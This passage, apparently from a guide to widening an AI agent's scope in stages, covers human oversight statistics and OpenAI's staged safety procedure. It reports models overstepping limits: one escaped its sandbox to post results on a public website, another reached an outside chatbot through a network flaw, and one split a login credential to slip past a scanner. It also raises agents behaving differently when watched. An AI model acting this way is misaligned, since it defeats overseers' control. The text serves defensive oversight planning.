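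Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. Users may also be adjusting the default settings to their taste. People who reach 750 sessions are heavy users, who may have trusted the agent more from the start. Neither rate measures how many mistakes got through.

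In a separate sample of individual actions by customers' agents, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. A staged plan would normally do the opposite, keeping people involved longest where the agent's record is weakest. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. For a long task, an owner could instead require approval at a few points, such as before any payment.

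OpenAI has had to reverse a stage. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods, which the company gave to a limited number of staff. The model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, which the company uses for internal messaging. After trying for an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on a public website.

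OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that judges the whole series of actions instead of each one separately. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Since these tests covered only known failures, it made sense for OpenAI to restore only limited access.

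OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out a general three-stage procedure: research, use by staff and release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving from one stage to the next.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on automatic filters. Before staff start using the model this way, OpenAI tests it partly by replaying records of real coding work.

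An incident on 20 September shows why it matters how quickly an agent's access can be withdrawn. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model in training used a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. Its system now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The shop could also set its payment system to suspend the agent after certain events, instead of waiting for a manager to decide.

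### Where stages help less

Widening scope in stages works best when the first failure is small and the owner can learn from it. If an agent's first mistake could delete the only copy of a customer database, starting with one agent instead of a hundred doesn't make that mistake less harmful. The owner needs a backup or a block on deletion before the first stage. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, but these included sending an email to a customer, which customer-service agents do routinely.

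Some failures take a long time to appear. Suppose the shop usually discovers a false claim 90 days after paying it. At 102 large refunds a month, the agent could pay 306 before the shop discovered the first mistake. If the shop counted each payment as a success the day it went out, it could complete stage 2 and most of the following months with no real evidence that the payments were correct. It should wait 90 days before counting a payment as a success, or have someone investigate the claims sooner.

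An agent may also act differently when it knows that a person will review its work. The shop can partly check for this in stage 2, because it chooses at random which refunds need approval and can avoid telling the agent which ones. If the agent's error rate differs when it knows, the shop can't rely on stage 1 to predict its behaviour without review. But 100 payments without a failure only support an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, so this comparison wouldn't detect a small difference. It also wouldn't detect an agent that behaves well until much larger sums are available.

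A capable agent might also learn what its reviewers overlook. When a scanner blocked one of the OpenAI model's actions because it contained a login credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. OpenAI warns that models working over long periods can learn what an approval system misses. The shop should therefore keep the $2,000 limit in the payment system even after the agent has passed every stage, because the limit works even if the agent stops behaving well.
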